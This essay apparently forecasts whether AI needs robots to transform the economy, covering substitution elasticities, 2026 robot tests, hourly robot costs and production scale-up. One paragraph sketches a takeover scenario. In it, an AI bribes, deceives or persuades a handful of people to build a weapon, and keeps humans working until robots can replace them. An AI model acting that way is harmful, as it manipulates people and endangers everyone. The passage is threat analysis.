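Unlimited remote work would at least double output if σ were about 0.58 or higher. With a remote share of 20%, which is closer to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' assumption, the ceilings on output fall to 1.25 times the baseline at σ = 0.5 and 2.4 times at σ = 0.8.

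Nobody knows the right value of σ, but Barnett thinks it is well above 1. He notes that about a third of American workers switched to remote work in 2020, yet output fell by only 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, even though many other people had stopped working altogether. He also uses skilled and unskilled labour as a stand-in for remote and physical work. A review of 682 estimates from 72 studies found that most put the elasticity between skilled and unskilled labour at 1 to 3, and suggested about 4 after correcting for publication bias. Barnett takes his pessimistic figure of 0.5 from the elasticity between food and other goods. With 100 to 1,000 times as much remote work, he finds that American output could double at σ = 0.5 and grow more than tenfold at σ = 10.

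The pandemic is weak evidence for such a high elasticity. The tasks that moved online in 2020 were the easiest to move, so they are a poor guide to roofing or nursing, and government spending also supported output. A critic of Barnett's analysis raised both points and added a more basic one, that the elasticity needn't stay constant as remote work grows a thousandfold. He modelled an economy with an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm, each of which needs some remote work and some physical work. At first, customers switch easily from bricklaying to accounting, so the overall elasticity starts slightly above 10. But neither firm can do without physical work, and output levels off at about 2.3 times its starting level.

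He chose those numbers to show that a bottleneck is possible, and they don't measure the real economy. Still, the example is a good reason to distrust the bottom row of the table, because extra accounting can't substitute for roof repairs. The first two rows seem a safer guide to what AI could do without robots. They show an increase of between two thirds and nearly eightfold, which is hard to describe as "pretty limited", the phrase Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use.

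### People as the AI's hands

One reader thought robots mattered little because an AGI without a body could post jobs on an online marketplace or persuade people to do what it wanted. Sanders agreed that an AGI could have great influence this way, but he didn't think that influence would meet the definition of transformative AGI. He wrote that it would be "a little silly" to say AI had automated all human work if only the chief executive were an AGI and everyone else still went to the office.

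He is right about the definition, but people could do much of the physical work that robots would do in the economy. Many workers earn less than the $10 an hour that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for a robot body, so in much of the world a person taking instructions from an AI through an earpiece would cost less than a $200,000 robot. AI could also make each person more productive, for example by guiding a novice through an electrical repair that now requires a trained electrician.

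People who lose remote jobs could take up physical ones. Suppose that the remote work producing 40% of output in the example above also employs 40% of workers. If half of them move, physical work grows by a third, and so does each ceiling. The ceiling at σ = 0.5 rises from 1.67 to 2.2. If all of them move, it reaches 2.8, and if AI guidance then makes everyone 50% more productive, it reaches 4.2.

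At that point the supply of people runs out. Robots would remove this limit because factories can make more of them, while a new worker takes about 20 years to grow up. This is a better economic argument for robot bodies than the one about jobs paying more than $25 an hour. It implies that AI could greatly change the economy without robots, but growth would eventually stall if physical and remote work are poor substitutes for each other.

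A takeover would need far less physical labor. A handful of people who had been bribed, deceived or won over might be enough to build a weapon, so a lack of robots is little protection against the single catastrophic act that Stein-Perlman and others worry about. An AI that wanted to do without people permanently would need robots for jobs such as repairing power lines. Until robots could do that work, the AI would have a reason to keep people alive and working, though not necessarily in charge.

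## How robots have progressed since 2023 and how fast output could grow

By late 2026 robots handled objects much better than in 2023, and some humanoids cost less than a car. The robot step also requires factories to make about 40 million robots a year that can do most manual jobs and last about 20,000 hours. Robots come closest to meeting the requirement on price, but they work slowly, which offsets much of the benefit of their low price.

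### Skill in factories and in unfamiliar rooms

In November 2026, Parada announced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The model turns camera images and an instruction into movements of a robot's arms and hands. DeepMind tested it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, using Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid. The robot picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the right containers, while a second model kept track of the job. The robot succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

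This was a proof of concept, and DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, the task time or the line speed, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). One failure in 25 is a lot for a factory. If the 96% applies to each bracket, a set of ten would be right only 66% of the time, unless the robot noticed and corrected its mistakes. At 99.9% per bracket, 99% of sets would be right.

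DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 other tasks. Success rates rose by 30 to 100% over an earlier model, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20 to 30% faster. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), success rates rose from 0 to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29 to 75% for taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table, and from 0 to 52% for brushing rubbish into a dustpan. If DeepMind used the same robots for both models, they were already physically able to close the lid and lacked only the software. Since the robot step assumes a capable AI, such gains suggest that existing bodies are more capable than their test scores indicate.

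Fingers remain harder to control than simple grippers. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists a 74% success rate for the previous model, released in July 2026, at general picking and placing with a two-fingered gripper. With a more complex hand, the robot unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. Apollo 2's hand has 22 degrees of freedom, about as many as a human hand, so a shortage of joints no longer explains much of the difference.

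General-purpose language models can also control robots to some extent. The AI company Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they move the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller already trained to move the robot. DeepMind divided the work similarly at Mercedes.

The testers chose the settings for all these tests. *Where Autonomy Works*, which Rivière and Denain (2026) wrote for the research group Epoch AI, gives an outside view of how robots cope elsewhere. It reviews the evidence on 14 tasks as of February 2026. Eleven involve manipulation, and only one of these, picking and placing varied items in warehouses, was in full commercial use. Three more, including folding laundry, worked reasonably well in the laboratory. On the other seven, including cleaning a kitchen and assembling IKEA furniture, robots had serious limits or had barely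 started.

Rivière and Denain identify transfer, the ability to cope with new objects and places, as the main bottleneck. The best results they found came from Physical Intelligence, a robotics company that used data from about 104 homes to train a model to tidy bedrooms. In homes it had never seen, the model did nearly as well as one trained in those homes, although it often failed on the first try. The company ran these tests itself, but they are directly relevant to the robot step, which requires bodies that work in places nobody has prepared. Amazon's Vulcan arm handles fragile goods at close to human speed, but it works in an area closed to people and can barely move around.

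### Whether cameras can replace touch

Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), expects today's training methods to leave robots far less dexterous than people. Companies such as Figure and Tesla hope that robots will learn dexterity from large amounts of video, much as other programs learned to recognize speech and produce language. Brooks answers that the earlier programs learned from signals that engineers had already processed. Engineers cut speech into short frames and split it into frequency bands, partly with techniques developed for telephone networks. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, with about 1,000 at each fingertip, and video does not record what they sense.

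Brooks cites an experiment by Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. Brooks concludes that robots will need better touch sensing than any laboratory has built, and that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. That would put it after 2035, leaving little time before factories would have to reach full output in 2038.

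But the woman did light the match without feeling in her fingertips, though slowly and clumsily, using sight and the remaining sensation in her hand. Benjie Holson, who devised the household challenges for robots and works with Brooks at a robotics company, had expected robots to need force sensors to turn a key or spread peanut butter. He told Scientific American that Physical Intelligence's robots did both with cameras alone, after training on more demonstrations.

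Holson's examples show that robots can do some delicate tasks without touch, but not that they can do them well enough to be useful. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average across Holson's challenges. The robot that opened a lock with a key was about five times slower than a person, and the company did not show it opening any other locks. So Brooks could still be right about when humanoids will make money, even if he is wrong about what robots can do with cameras.

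Brooks's doubts about walking matter less. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass and can hurt someone badly if it falls. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot. He also expects plenty of "humanoids" by about 2040, many of them with wheels instead of legs. The robot step allows any shape of body, so wheels would do for most kitchens and warehouses, though not for ladders and scaffolding, but a robot of any shape would still need good hands.

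### What human operators still do

Robots still depend heavily on teleoperation, starting with their training. In the usual method, as Holson describes it, a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model then learns to copy the movements. In 2025 Holson guessed from videos that this method gave a precision of one to three centimetres, which is good enough for handling towels but not for most electrical work.

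Operators also take over from robots that are already at work. Loki Robotics ran cleaning robots in eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but many unusual situations required a person to step in. Rivière and Denain thought that a person was probably controlling 1X's humanoid Neo when it watered plants in a demonstration. By contrast, a robot from DYNA Robotics needed no human help with the very uniform task of folding napkins. It folded more than 850 in 24 hours, and 99.4% of them came out right.

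Training robots by teleoperation weakens Sanders' argument that nobody hired remote operators because the bodies weren't good enough. A robot can learn a task this way only if a person can do the task with the robot's body. By 2026, people could fold shirts and turn keys with robot bodies. The bodies may still be too slow or fragile for employers to want them, but they can clearly do more than the 2023 market suggested.

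### What an hour of robot work costs

The table uses prices from Rivière and Denain. The first cost column divides each price by 20,000 hours. The other two assume the robot works at a quarter of human speed, because Rivière and Denain found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. All the figures leave out upkeep.

| Robot | Listed price | Cost per robot hour | Cost of one human hour's work | Service life needed to keep that under $10 |
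|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | $13,500 | $0.68 | $2.70 | 5,400 hours |
| 1X Neo | $20,000 | $1 | $4 | 8,000 hours |
| Galaxea R1 Lite | $40,000 | $2 | $8 | 16,000 hours |
| Figure 03 | $130,000 | $6.50 | $26 | 52,000 hours |

All four are priced well below $200,000. But at a quarter of human speed, a robot that lasts 20,000 hours has to cost $50,000 or less, and the Figure 03 would exceed the entire $25 ceiling even before the cost of its AI. Rivière and Denain consider speed a minor problem because a robot can work 20 hours a day. Longer days let a slow robot finish more work each day, but they don't lower the cost per hour of human work, because the robot also wears out sooner. At a quarter of human speed, the number of robots needed would also rise from 40 million a year to 160 million.

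A listed price also doesn't show that a robot's work is worth that price. None of the four can do most manual jobs. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which unloads boxes in the warehouses of the clothing company Gap, does work that businesses pay for, and it appears to be faster than a person. Rivière and Denain estimate that it costs $300,000 to $500,000, or $15 to $25 an hour over 20,000 hours. Stretch would therefore have to be at least one and a half times as fast as a person to meet the $10 limit. It does only one job, and an employee has to bring it to the right place.

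The lifespan of the cheaper robots is much harder to judge from their record so far. Loki's robots worked eight-hour shifts for six months, which comes to about 1,040 hours if they worked five days a week. This is a minimum lifespan, since the robots presumably did not all break down at the end. Spread over 1,040 hours, the price of a Neo comes to $19 an hour and that of a Figure 03 to $125. These estimates combine one company's price with another's working hours, but they show how much the hourly cost depends on whether the robots last another 19,000 hours.

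The hands will probably wear out first. Brooks wrote in 2025 that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Owners could replace worn hands, and a $5,000 hand that lasted 2,000 hours would add $2.50 to the cost of each hour of use. Customers can also rent. 1X offers Neo for $500 a month, which is $3 an hour for someone who uses it 2,000 hours a year, or $12 for the equivalent of an hour of human work if Neo works at a quarter of human speed. If a rented Neo breaks early, 1X bears at least part of the loss.

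Robot prices may keep falling. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs had recently fallen by 40% a year, compared with an earlier forecast of 15 to 20%. The Figure 03 would cost less than $50,000 in two years if its price fell by 40% a year, or in four to six years if it fell by 15 to 20%.

### The growth needed to reach 40 million a year

Epoch AI argues in *How fast could robot production scale up* that output would lag even if robots became capable overnight, because factories must build each one from physical parts. The required growth depends on current output. Counting every humanoid sold would overstate that starting point, since few if any can do most manual jobs. The table gives the yearly growth needed from three possible levels of output in 2026.

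| Output in 2026 | Growth to reach 40 million in 2038 | Growth to reach 40 million in 2042 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% a year | 68% a year |
| 100,000 | 65% a year | 45% a year |
| 1 million | 36% a year | 26% a year |

Output would have to double every year for twelve years, starting from 10,000 robots. Tesla grew a little more slowly. If it started with 500 cars a year, it had to grow about 79% a year to reach a million in 13 years. A whole industry can grow faster than one company because new firms keep joining, but few industries have doubled every year for that long.

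If annual output reached 40 million robots only in 2042, that would be too late for the original target. If each robot works 4,000 hours a year and lasts five years, between 90 and 135 million would be in service at the end of 2042, depending on the starting point. Doing 800 billion hours of work a year would take 200 million robots, even if they worked as fast as humans. Amazon's robot fleet, mostly machines with limited autonomy, had passed one million by early 2026.

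### Car factories and robots that build robots

Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, argues that output could grow far faster than this once robots can replace human labour. He expects mass production to lower the price from about $100,000 to less than $10,000, and the running cost to less than $1 an hour. He thinks people would want about a billion robots a year at that price. Car makers could supply them within five years by converting their factories, since a billion robots would need about as much material as the cars those factories make now.

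The comparison of materials is sound. At 70 kilograms each, a billion robots would weigh 70 million tonnes, about as much as 47 million cars at 1.5 tonnes each. The 40 million robots in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' example would weigh about as much as 1.9 million cars, so converting a small part of the car industry would provide enough metal and floor space.

Parts are a bigger problem. A robot with 50 degrees of freedom needs roughly 50 small motors, most with gears, so making 40 million robots a year would take about two billion motors. Compact motors also commonly use rare-earth magnets, and two kilograms per robot would add up to 80,000 tonnes a year. Converting car factories to assemble robots would not supply the motors or the magnets. Todd has also mentioned lithium for batteries as a possible limit above 100 million robots a year. Suppliers can expand too, but mines and magnet plants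 take years to build, and investors may not pay for them until they see a working robot.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, compared the plan with wartime production in a comment on *How quickly could robots scale up*. He recalled that combat aircraft output in the Second World War rose about tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. At that pace, robot output would grow from 10,000 a year to 40 million in about ten years. That pace would be hard to match, because governments at war bought every aircraft they could get and factories already knew how to make them.

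Todd expects superintelligent AI to make expansion two to ten times faster than in the past, partly because the first robots could work day and night building more factories. Forethought describes a similar sequence, in which AI first directs human workers and robots later take over the factories. Once robots build robots, a larger fleet can produce new ones faster. A fleet that doubled every year would grow from one million to 200 million in less than eight years, while one that doubled every two years would take about fifteen.

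People could start the first stage without better robots. The second stage requires robots that are good at assembly, one of the tasks robots do worst. In Rivière and Denain's review, the robot that came closest to assembling IKEA furniture positioned wooden planks while a person put in the screws. The need for training data could also delay the first capable robot, but it should delay later ones much less, because manufacturers can copy a learned skill to every robot with the same body.

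Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* gives a slower estimate of ten to twenty years to get from a prototype with all the necessary human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. It compares robots with Waymo's driverless taxis, which already work but need years of factory building and regulatory approval before they can replace most taxi drivers. On this estimate, the prototype would have to exist by 2033 for even 100 million robots to be at work by 2043. On Todd's five-year timeline, a capable robot could also arrive as late as 2033 and makers could still reach full output by 2038. At the wartime pace, makers would have to be producing 10,000 capable robots a year by about 2028.
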